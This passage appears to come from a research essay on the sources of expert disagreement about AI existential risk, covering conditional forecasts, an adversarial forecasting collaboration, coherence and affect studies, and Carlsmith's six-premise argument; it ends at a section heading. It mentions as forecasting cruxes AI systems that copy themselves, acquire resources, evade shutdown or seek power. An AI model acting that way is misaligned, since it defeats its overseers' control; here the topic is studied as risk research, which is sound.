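Exposure to safety ideas could also be a common cause of experts' beliefs, separate from temperament. In Field's survey, those who knew the safety literature were more worried, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes this to mean that experts disagree partly because some have had more of this exposure. Someone who reads a book about instrumental convergence may come away thinking both that advanced AIs will resist shutdown and that catastrophe is likely, whatever her personality. Such an effect could be large, since 63% of Field's respondents had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence".

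Familiarity may produce both beliefs directly, or it may produce one from which readers infer the other. If readers infer catastrophe from what they learn about shutdown, familiarity should stop predicting their estimates of catastrophe once you hold their views on shutdown constant. Familiarity is also much easier to change than a temperamental trait such as anxiety, because people can be taught a concept.

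Familiarity with a single term probably doesn't explain much of the clustering. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at about .23 with views on whether the risks are overstated. If it also correlated at .23 with each of two cruxes, controlling for it would reduce the cruxes' correlation with each other only from .45 to .42. Field asked about four safety concepts, and combining them would give a more reliable measure. If each question has a reliability of .4 and all four measure the same familiarity, the combined score would correlate at about .31 with each crux, and controlling for it would reduce the correlation between the cruxes to .39. Field's appendix gives the correlations between beliefs and familiarity, so readers could repeat this calculation with the real figures.

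A larger drop would still be ambiguous, because worry may lead people to read more about safety. As with self-descriptions, adjusting for something the beliefs caused can reduce a correlation from .45 to .32. In Field's results, the most concerned experts reported knowing more about safety but were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts, so a habit of claiming to know technical terms can't easily explain their answers about safety.

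Researchers could test whether familiarity causes worry by offering a course on safety concepts to a randomly chosen half of a group of engineers.

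## What do people's own conditional forecasts reveal?

Researchers who compare traits and cruxes have to work out for themselves how a respondent gets from one belief to another. They can also just ask. A forecaster can say how likely catastrophe is, how likely a crux is to turn out a certain way, and how likely catastrophe would be in each case. If her four answers are consistent, then

P(catastrophe) = P(crux) × P(catastrophe if crux) + P(not crux) × P(catastrophe if not crux)

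Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of a forecaster who puts catastrophe at 25% and gives some reassuring event a 20% chance. If the event happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%:

20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 25%

Her estimate could fall by about 19 points or rise by about 5. The fall would be four times as large, but the rise is four times as likely, so she expects no change on average. If she expected her estimate to rise on average, she should raise it now.

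Answers like these describe one person's beliefs, so a researcher doesn't have to assume that differences between 111 experts reflect how any of them reasons. But the answers don't show which belief the forecaster inferred from the other. By Bayes' rule, this forecaster should also think that if a catastrophe happens, there is a 5% chance that the reassuring event came first (20% × 6.2% / 25%). Someone who started from the estimate of catastrophe and worked back to the crux could give the same four numbers.

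### Two ways to measure a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues call their first measure the value of information. It is how much a person expects to learn about catastrophe by finding out how the crux turned out. The calculation uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new estimate p is from an old estimate q:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The value of information is the average divergence over the two possible answers:

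P(crux) × KL(estimate if crux, estimate now) + P(not crux) × KL(estimate if not crux, estimate now)

Rosenberg and colleagues divide a crux's value by the value of knowing whether AI causes a catastrophe, because no question could be more informative. The crux in the example has about 5% of this maximum value. For a forecaster who starts at 1%, a crux with a 20% chance of raising her forecast to 3.37% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.41% has about 9.5%.

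A crux has little value of information if the forecaster is almost sure how it will turn out, and none if she wouldn't expect the outcome to change her forecast. One forecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* files puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% and the chance of a set of events involving severe cyberattacks at 15%. Her estimate for catastrophe would still be 3% if those events happened, so this crux has no value of information for her.

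The second measure, the value of discrimination, is for two people. It is how much less they can expect to disagree once they know the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues add together the divergences in both directions, which for estimates a and b simplifies to

disagreement = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b)

The measure is two people's current disagreement minus their average disagreement after they learn whether the crux occurs. Because they may differ about how likely the crux is, the average uses the geometric mean of their odds.

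Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 60% chance and Bob gives it 1%. Alice is 99% sure AGI is coming, and Bob is 99% sure it isn't. Both would put catastrophe at 60% if AGI came. If it didn't, Alice would still say 60% and Bob would say 0.4%. Their disagreement therefore disappears if AGI comes and grows by about a fifth if it doesn't. Using a compromise probability of 50% for AGI, it falls by about 40% on average.

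The formula implies that a crux can bring two people closer, on average, only if they disagree about how likely it is. If both give it a 5% chance, neither expects their forecast to change on average, and their expected disagreement either stays the same or grows. So the value of discrimination tests one explanation, that people disagree about catastrophe because they disagree about whether something else will happen.

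### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used these measures in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, from its 2022 tournament. All 11 had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The concerned group consisted of 11 researchers who worked on AI safety or knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

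For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued on a forum. They also held video calls with members of the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the end, the groups were almost as far apart as before. The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI just after GPT-4's release, which was news from outside the project.

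Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of this. Each group could list most of the other's best arguments in terms the other group would have recognised. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out one notable gap. The skeptics' account of the concerned position left out the concerned group's first argument, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

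People in such projects also often keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said after collaborating with opponents in their own fields. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Those scholars could run new studies together, whereas the AI forecasters mostly exchanged arguments.

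### The cruxes they found

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. The participants then spent about ten minutes on each of 33 forecasting questions and about an hour on each of four more detailed ones. The table shows six of the events they considered, with the median answers reported by Rosenberg and colleagues. For comparison, the groups' starting estimates of catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%. The last column gives the median for the 121 pairs of one person from each group.

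| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: catastrophe if it happens | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% | falls 5.4% |
| Major powers at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% | falls 2.1% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% | falls 0.6% |
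| US growth averages 4% or more | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% | falls 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | rises 2.0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% | rises 10.3% |

The alignment problem is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The median participant in each group gave it a 5% chance of being solved, so learning whether it had been solved would not bring two such people closer together, even though a solution would greatly relieve the concerned one.

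The strongest crux, and the best one for 49 of the 121 pairs, was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find the abilities in the first row. In the median pair, a concerned participant (alias Yael) started at 22.9% and a skeptic (alias Blake) started at 0.2%. Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance, and would move to 30.5% if a group made it and 19.4% if none did. Blake gave it a 15% chance, and would move to 0.22% if a group made it and 0.196% if none did.

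At the compromise probability of 22%, the expected gap between Yael and Blake is about 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use, the reduction is 5.35%. It depends on Yael becoming less worried if evaluators don't find these abilities, because the gap would widen if they did. Either way, Yael's estimate would still be at least about 100 times Blake's, so their disagreement has little to do with whether AI systems will have these abilities by 2030.

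That is evidence against one near-term crux explaining the whole dispute, but several cruxes together might explain much more. For at least half of each group, the best single question provided more than 5% of the maximum value of information. Ten unrelated questions that each provided 5% would together provide at least half. But real cruxes overlap, and Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts that assumed several events at once, so nobody knows how much a realistic set would explain.

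The skeptics also seem less stubborn if you separate how likely they think an event is from how much it would change their view. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the value of information for the skeptics using the concerned group's probabilities for each crux. The median value of the evaluators' finding rose about 120-fold, because many skeptics would learn a lot from such a finding but think it very unlikely. The median value of alignment researchers changing their minds stayed at zero, because the median skeptic would not change their own view in response.

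### Whose change of mind counts?

For each group, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' top question was about superforecasters' estimates, and its median value was 1.15% of the maximum. The concerned group's was about alignment researchers' estimates, at 2.43%. The concerned group would also learn a little from superforecasters' estimates (0.43%). Rankings based on 11 people are uncertain, but each group's top question usually stayed near the top when Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants.

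If participants expect to change their minds when people they trust do, they may be taking their views from a group. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treat such a change among trusted peers as a sign that strong evidence has appeared. That would be forward inference, with the peers' opinion as a premise. The forecasts would be the same in both cases. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could ask participants what they would believe if their peers changed their minds for reasons the participants had read and found weak.

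Another result is hard to explain by a chain of inference that everyone in a group shares. The concerned group gave a median probability of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, compared with 2% for the skeptics. But six concerned participants said such growth would lower the risk of catastrophe, and five said it would raise it. Some thought it would show that people could control very capable systems, and others thought it would show that dangerous systems were on the way. In an ordinary survey of these 22 people, expecting explosive growth would correlate with fearing catastrophe, even though about half of the concerned group saw such growth as a good sign.

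### Different starting points

The two groups agreed on some long-run questions. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave an 88% chance. The groups also gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm at some point in the next thousand years, 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. Severe harm meant extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being. The concerned group expected most of that risk before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the whole period. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

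Timing matters a great deal to the dispute, but the relevant timescale is centuries, so a crux that resolves by 2030 can't capture much of the disagreement about it. Rosenberg and colleagues saw different starting assumptions behind the dates. The skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants began from what happened to other large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would survive alongside something smarter.

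These assumptions could come from a shared disposition, or they could be further beliefs about history that nobody turned into a forecasting question. The concerned group's greater trust in long theoretical arguments seems more like a disposition. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this trust counts as a general outlook only if the group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. Another suggested that people who predict a break with precedent have to rely on theory, whatever kind of argument they prefer. Neither objection can be resolved with the project's data, because its questions were only about AI.

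### Disagreement about AI progress or about its effects?

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) use conditional forecasts to separate disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about its economic effects at a given rate of progress. They asked economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and what would happen to the US economy in each case. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

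Suppose two forecasters both expect growth of 4% after rapid progress and 2% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 25% chance and the other 50%. Their overall forecasts are 2.5% and 3%. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 50% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 3% growth with it and the other 6%. Their overall forecasts are 2.5% and 4%. The second gap is three times as large as the first, and because variance is based on squared differences, it contributes nine times as much variance.

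In AI experts' GDP forecasts for 2050, disagreement between forecasters within the same scenario accounts for 31.1% of the total variance. Disagreement about how probable each scenario is accounts for 0.4%, and individual experts' uncertainty about the outcome accounts for the remaining 68.5%. Measured in percentage points of growth rather than variance, the typical disagreement within scenarios is about nine times the typical disagreement due to different scenario probabilities. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and much less about how fast AI will improve.

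Part of the reason is that the scenarios don't differ much in their effect on growth. The median forecast in each group is 2.5% overall, and experts expect about 4% after rapid progress. A 30-point disagreement about the chance of rapid progress therefore changes a typical growth forecast by only about half a percentage point. The scenarios also describe only what AI can do by 2030. Two experts may agree on that but disagree about how quickly companies will adopt AI, or how much it will improve between 2030 and 2050. The decomposition counts both as disagreements about economic effects, though the second is about AI progress.

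The result may not hold for forecasts of AI catastrophe. Many economists in the study based their forecasts on historical growth rates, which keeps the forecasts close together. There is no comparable record of past AI catastrophes, so experts' forecasts within a scenario could vary far more. But the pace of progress could also matter more for catastrophe than it does for growth, which would make forecasts differ more across scenarios.

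The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives some idea of how much experts' risk forecasts depend on the pace of AI progress. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its expert panel for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people died within five years. The median forecast was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress by 2030 is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

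Rapid progress therefore raises the median estimate of risk by 2100 fivefold. Forecasters on both sides explained that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. This is forward inference, at least as they describe it. However, experts who see slow and rapid scenarios on the same form may also feel they ought to give different figures.

Still, the effect is small compared with some of the disagreements between people. Two experts who both accept the figures of 2% and 10%, but are certain of opposite scenarios, would differ by 8 points. In 2023, the median skeptic and the median concerned participant started 25 points apart, on a more extreme outcome. The difference between the scenarios is less than a third of that gap, in both percentage points and log-odds. If the panel's experts disagree as widely, most of their disagreement must be within scenarios too. Applying the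 variance decomposition to their risk forecasts would test this directly.

The formula for a single forecaster doesn't work with medians like these, because each may come from a different person. In the 2023 project, the concerned group's median estimate was 22% if China and Taiwan fought and 10% if they didn't. Both are below the group's overall median of 25%, which would be impossible for one consistent forecaster.

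### Would people update as they say?

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the fourth number, the chance of catastrophe if the crux fails, from the other three instead of asking for it. They dropped 13 forecasts, or 2% of the total, as logically incoherent, but this check is very weak for worried people. If someone puts catastrophe at 25% and the crux at 20%, any answer from 0% to 100% for catastrophe if the crux happens is coherent. For a skeptic who puts catastrophe at 0.1% and gives the crux the same 20% chance, any answer above 0.5% is incoherent. If some of the dropped forecasts were of this kind, the project excluded skeptics who expected to change their minds considerably. It would be better to ask for all four numbers and report how inconsistent they are.

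Asking people for conditional forecasts can also change their beliefs. One skeptic realised that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would prompt a new forecast, and that the new forecast would almost certainly be higher. By the averaging rule, the current forecast was too low, so this participant raised it tenfold. The exercise itself may therefore have created some of the consistency in people's answers.

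The answers also depend on how long people think. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The concerned participants' median estimate of catastrophe if this happened was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. With more thought, they went from treating the event as a sign of higher risk to treating it as a sign of slightly lower risk.

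Two people may also imagine different events when they read the same question. If asked to suppose that an AI has resisted shutdown, a worried person may picture a system that defies governments, while an unworried person may picture a harmless technicality. They would then seem to draw different conclusions from the same fact. Most participants also seem to have considered everything they could infer from the event. For example, someone asked to suppose that the US had passed strict AI rules might infer that something alarming had happened first. A conditional question therefore changes several beliefs at once, unlike an experiment that changes only one.

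There is a little evidence on whether people update as they say they will. Concerned participants often expected cruxes about particular policies to make little difference to their estimates. Yet a few lowered their estimates substantially during the project because policymakers were paying more attention to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this inconsistent. It may not be, since a broad change in public opinion matters more than one set of rules, but it suggests that people are poor at predicting which events will change their estimates.

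Finally, conditional forecasts can hide the effect of a general disposition such as pessimism. If pessimism raises all of a forecaster's estimates, it raises both her estimate of catastrophe if the crux happens and her estimate if it doesn't. It may barely change the difference between the two, which is the part that reflects inference. We would therefore expect forecasters to disagree within scenarios if they differ in general pessimism, but also if they disagree about cruxes that nobody asked about.

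A disposition might also determine which inferences people will make. The median skeptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators showed that AI had dangerous abilities, but would not lower it if experts accepted a theoretical solution to alignment. Such a person infers one belief from another, but only from the kind of evidence they trust. Researchers could test this by asking the same forecasters conditional questions about pandemics or financial crises, and checking whether the people who ignore theoretical results about AI also ignore them in those fields.

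## Do people reason backwards from their overall estimate?

A forecaster can give consistent conditional forecasts whether they started from those or from the overall estimate, and survey correlations don't show which belief was inferred from the other. Psychologists have studied backward reasoning by changing a person's conclusion, or by measuring belief in the premises while the person is still forming the conclusion. Nearly all of this research concerns lawsuits, power stations and climate policy, so it shows how people can reason about AI risk but not how often they reason that way.

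### Good and bad reasons to revise a premise

One reason reverse inference can happen is motivated reasoning, in which a person wants a conclusion to be true and judges the premises accordingly. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe it as reverse-engineering the normal process of deciding to produce the pattern of beliefs a person wants. For example, a researcher might look for a flaw in an argument because he has publicly put the risk below 1%.

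Coherence-seeking doesn't require any such wish. Someone who leans towards a conclusion starts to find the arguments for it stronger and the arguments against it weaker, because their views then fit together.

People may also rely on a general feeling about AI whenever they answer a question about it. That feeling would then be a common cause of their answers. This is easy to mistake for reverse inference, because a person's overall estimate may be based mostly on the same feeling.

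Finally, it can be perfectly rational to revise a premise because of a conclusion. Take the person from the earlier example, who gives a 50% chance that AI will be hard to control, a 40% chance of catastrophe if it is, and a 2% chance if it isn't. Her overall estimate is 21%. By Bayes' rule,

P(hard to control if catastrophe) = 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.21 = 95%

P(hard to control if no catastrophe) = 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.79 = 38%

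Suppose she learns that forecasters with an excellent record are more worried than she is, and she raises her estimate of catastrophe to 40%. If their figure tells her nothing else about control, her new probability that AI will be hard to control should be

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 38% = 61%

So a 19-point rise in her conclusion justifies an 11-point rise in her premise. If the premise rose by 30 points, something other than this calculation would have contributed. She also needs grounds for the conclusion that don't come from the premise. If she raised her estimate of catastrophe only because control had begun to seem harder, the higher estimate gives her no reason to think control is harder still.

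### Verdicts that change the evidence

Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, gave 50 students an invented lawsuit. Quest, a software company, was suing an investor, Jack Smith, for libel because its share price had collapsed after he posted a negative message about it online. The two sides disagreed on six points. Some were factual, such as whether Smith had acted out of spite. Others were about law or policy, such as whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

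Before the students heard about Quest, they rated the same six points in unrelated settings, with different companies and people. They then read the case and rated the points again, with instructions to put off their verdict. Half of them stated a preliminary leaning just before these ratings and half just after. Finally, everyone gave a verdict and rated the points once more.

The students split almost evenly, with 49% finding for Quest and 51% for Smith, yet 93% were at least moderately confident in their verdict. Their ratings had shifted towards a consistent position while they were still supposed to be delaying their verdict. In two further experiments, ratings also shifted among students who had only been asked to memorise or understand the case.

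Motivated reasoning is an unlikely explanation, since the students had nothing to gain from either verdict. Rational updating also seems unlikely, because Smith's motives are not evidence about whether the internet resembles a telephone system, and the students had no independent evidence about who should win.

An earlier experiment by Holyoak and Simon (1999), summarised in the 2001 paper, is closer to how a crux is supposed to work. The researchers made one of the 12 arguments more favourable to one side, and more students then ruled for that side, which is forward inference. But the students' ratings of the other arguments also shifted, including unrelated ones. After deciding, students had difficulty recalling their earlier ratings. An AI researcher who says she worked out her view of control first and her estimate of catastrophe afterwards may therefore be sincere but mistaken.

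In *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, Simon, Snow and Read (2004) offer some evidence that a lasting disposition does not explain these shifts. Using another complicated legal case, they varied the strength of the evidence and the standard of proof. Both changed how many people chose each verdict, but the pattern of shifts stayed the same. The pattern was also similar among participants with different attitudes. When participants changed their preferred verdict, their view of the facts changed to match. A fixed trait can't easily explain this last result, because it would stay the same when the verdict changed.

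A passing feeling is harder to rule out. Students who hear something good about Smith may come to like him, and then give him the benefit of the doubt on everything. Simon, Stenstrom and Read (2015), in *The Coherence Effect*, tested this by having people judge a complicated social relationship. Changing the facts changed how people felt about the person involved, and changing their feelings or the outcome they wanted changed how they interpreted the facts. Feelings and inferences seem to belong to the same process, which the researchers model as a network where conclusions, facts and emotions strengthen or weaken one another until they settle into a stable pattern. This is the network account of beliefs applied within one person, over about half an hour.

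The legal studies are good evidence that people's conclusions can influence their premises when they judge an unfamiliar and ambiguous case. The effect may be weaker in AI experts, who have had years to think and who base some of their premises on technical knowledge that is hard to adjust to fit a conclusion. But it may also be stronger, because small adjustments could have accumulated over those years.

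### One feeling, two judgements

Technologies with large benefits can be risky or safe, yet people who think a technology is very beneficial tend to think it is less risky. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposes that people derive both judgements from how they feel about the technology, a shortcut called the affect heuristic.

Students seem to rely more on a general impression when hurried, though the samples behind this finding were small. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, giving half of them about five seconds per item. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across students was −.71 under time pressure and .07 without it. The average over all 23 items was −.37 under pressure and −.12 without. If the students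 had instead weighed risks against benefits and reported the balance whichever question they were asked, time pressure should have weakened the negative correlation.

In their second experiment, Finucane and colleagues gave over 200 students in Oregon short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student read only about risks or only about benefits. After students read a text describing nuclear power as low in risk, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10, and their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't mention benefits.

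The effect on individuals was less consistent. The texts changed the rating they were meant to change in only half of the cases. In those cases, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time, and otherwise did not change.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four kinds of text had the predicted effect:

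| What the text described | What it left out | Average change in the rating of what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefits | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefits | +0.74 |
| High benefits | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risk | −0.14 |

Reading that a technology had few benefits didn't make it seem riskier, though it should have if people were relying only on a feeling. Efendic and colleagues suggest that such texts may not evoke much feeling, or that people know useless technologies are rarely allowed to be dangerous. They point out that neither experiment shows that the effect worked through feelings.

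Readers could infer something about risk from the nuclear texts. The high-benefit text says that nuclear power already supplies a substantial proportion of American electricity, and a reader could reasonably conclude that the authorities think it is safe enough. The low-benefit text says it supplies only a small percentage, which could suggest that fewer people are exposed to it. The replication is therefore stronger evidence that risk and benefit judgements are linked than it is for the explanation of that link. If the link also holds for AI, an article about AI discovering new drugs could lower readers' estimates of the chance that AI escapes human control, even if the article doesn't mention control.

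### Disliking the remedy

People may also doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies of this. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), participants in one experiment read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a proposed policy. Among Republicans, 22% expected at least that much warming when the policy was a carbon tax or another regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market, for example through green technology. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers. In a study of crime, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down violent break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

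This is the closest of the three lines of research to motivated reasoning. A person who rejects the conclusion of "Warming is serious, so we must regulate" can protect that position by rejecting the premise. A general dislike of climate science would not explain the result, because Republicans accepted the same claim more readily when it came with a different remedy. But the result could also arise without motivated reasoning, if people who see a forecast presented with a tax suspect that the source has a political agenda and therefore trust the forecast less.

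The size of the effect is uncertain. Duke University reports that each experiment had 120 to 188 participants, including Democrats. If 30 Republicans had read about each policy, the 95% confidence interval for the 33-point gap would run from about 10 to 56 points. *Science Denial Across the Political Divide* found that both liberals and conservatives rejected the correct reading of study results that conflicted with their attitudes. This supports motivated reasoning in general, but the study did not test whether disliking a remedy makes people disbelieve in the problem.

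The remedies proposed for AI risk vary at least as much as those for climate change. A researcher who thinks a pause would be a disaster might find the argument that AI risks catastrophe less convincing when it comes with a call for a pause than when it comes with a call for better safety engineering.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to reason forwards from explicit premises to an estimate of AI risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he gives six premises about what will happen by 2070. He assigns each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the probabilities to get his overall estimate.

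| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
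| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Small changes to the premises can change the product a lot. Lowering every figure by 5 points would make the product about 3%, and raising them all by 5 points would make it over 8%. Carlsmith's low and high values give about 1% and 40%. A person who already had a total in mind could therefore reach it by slightly adjusting each premise, without any single figure looking strange. With six equal premises, 61% each gives a total of 5%, and 79% each gives about 25%.

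Carlsmith checked his answer by restating the argument with three premises, and again got about 5%. He doubted that this did much to remove framing effects, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. We would also expect the two estimates to agree if he had worked backwards from an overall estimate he already had.

He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI can't account for all of that through the first premise alone, because raising that premise from 65% to 100% takes the product only to about 8%. At least one other premise must have gone up. That could still be forward inference, for example if he thought faster progress left less time to solve the control problem. We can't tell from the new total whether he revised the premises first.

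Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of the premises makes the result too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, calls this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. To estimate the fifth premise properly, you have to imagine a world in which the first four have come true, and people may not adjust their assumptions enough. They may also be reluctant to give a probability like 95% to anything controversial. These errors compound, so someone who gives six premises 70% each when they should give 80% ends up with 12% instead of 26%. A chain of premises also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's total, for example, excludes catastrophes that don't centre on AI systems seeking power.

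The number of premises is also partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which covers similar material, separately lists the claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. Someone who added this claim to Carlsmith's list at 80%, forgetting that the other figures already reflect it, would lower the overall estimate from 5% to 4%.

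Splitting up the argument is still useful, because a vivid story of catastrophe can seem likely even if it needs several doubtful things to happen, and listing them makes that visible. But the format can distort the total in either direction, depending on which outcome the analyst splits into steps. If the analyst instead lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and gives each an 80% chance, the chance of survival is only 26%.

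### Reasons given on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong traced disagreements about AI to their root premises, using arguments that guests made in conversation on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. They had language models extract each guest's conclusions and supporting premises. On existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. In one pair, LeCun argues that AI will improve gradually and that good AI systems will defend people against bad ones, while Yampolskiy argues that nobody can keep a self-modifying system safe forever and that there is no second chance.

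The two sides mostly disagreed about causes and forecasts. Facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. We would expect this pattern whether people reason forwards from different causal beliefs or backwards from their conclusions. A guest who is already sure of the conclusion has little room to dispute established facts, but can much more easily adjust claims about what will happen or what would cause it.

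The method also makes arguments look more orderly than they were when spoken. In 76% of cases, the argument for a conclusion had at least one unstated premise, which the models filled in on the assumption that the speaker meant to be coherent. About a third of the causal premises in the collection were unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, so the reconstructions seem faithful to what the guests said. But the researchers make no claim about why guests argue as they do, and they warn that the reasoning people express may differ from the reasoning that led to their opinion.

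Some guests appeared on the podcast more than once, and their interviews might contain better evidence. If a guest replaced one argument for catastrophe with another but kept the same conclusion, the conclusion probably didn't depend on the first argument.

### Tests for AI beliefs

The simplest experiment would randomise the order of the questions. Half the participants would give Carlsmith's six probabilities and then a direct estimate of the same catastrophe, and the other half would start with the direct estimate. Each group's first answers would provide a baseline for the other group's second answers. Suppose direct estimates average 20% when they come first and 12% when they come after the premises, while the product of the premises averages 5% when they come first and 9% when they come after the direct estimate. Each kind of answer would then be influencing the other. If the probabilities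 people give for a single premise have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, detecting a 5-point shift 80% of the time would take about 390 people in each group.

Answers could differ between the question orders because respondents want to look consistent on the form. Finding no difference would not rule out reverse inference either, because people may adjust their answers before they state an overall estimate. In the Quest case, ratings shifted while the students were still putting off their verdict, and most AI experts formed a view long before they were surveyed. Researchers could take a baseline, as in the Quest case, from people who are new to the subject. Before mentioning AI, they could ask whether a bank could shut down a faulty trading program in time, and then see how the answers change when the same question is part of an argument about catastrophe.

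Comparing the product of each person's premise probabilities with her direct estimate is also useful, but mainly when the two differ, because a match is compatible with reasoning in either direction. If an expert's premises multiply to 5% and her direct estimate is 20%, she can't have got one from the other by multiplying. Researchers could show her the discrepancy and see which figure she changes. If she keeps the 20% and raises the premises, she is trusting her overall estimate more than her premises, though perhaps for a good reason, such as knowing that people tend to set the premises too low.

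The most direct test is to give people evidence about the conclusion alone. Researchers could record participants' premises and conditional forecasts, then some weeks later tell a random half of them a group of accurate forecasters' estimate of the chance of catastrophe, without the forecasters' reasons. If beliefs about control then change, the influence ran from the conclusion back to the premise. Each participant's earlier answers show how large a change is justified, as with the rise from 50% to 61%. The researchers should also ask about something the forecast has little bearing on, such as how useful AI is in diagnosing cancer. If that rating falls too, a general feeling about AI is a better explanation than an inference about control.

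Rational updating and coherence-seeking sometimes predict changes in opposite directions. Suppose a participant thinks that AI could cause a catastrophe either by escaping control or by helping terrorists, gives each a 10% chance, and considers them independent. If she is told to assume that a catastrophe has happened, she should put the chance that terrorists caused or helped to cause it at 53%. If she then learns that an AI had escaped control, which was enough by itself to cause the catastrophe, that chance should fall back to 10%, because the escape already explains the catastrophe. Someone seeking coherence, or answering from a general sense of alarm, would be more likely to keep the figure high or even raise it.

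## Can following the same people over time show which belief moves first?

Panel surveys put the same questions to the same people on several occasions, or waves, so researchers can look for which belief changes first. If an expert decides in March that AI will be hard to control and raises her estimate of catastrophe in June, forward inference looks more likely than reverse inference. But the most common way of analysing panel surveys can make one belief appear to lead another when neither affects the other.

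### The cross-lagged panel model

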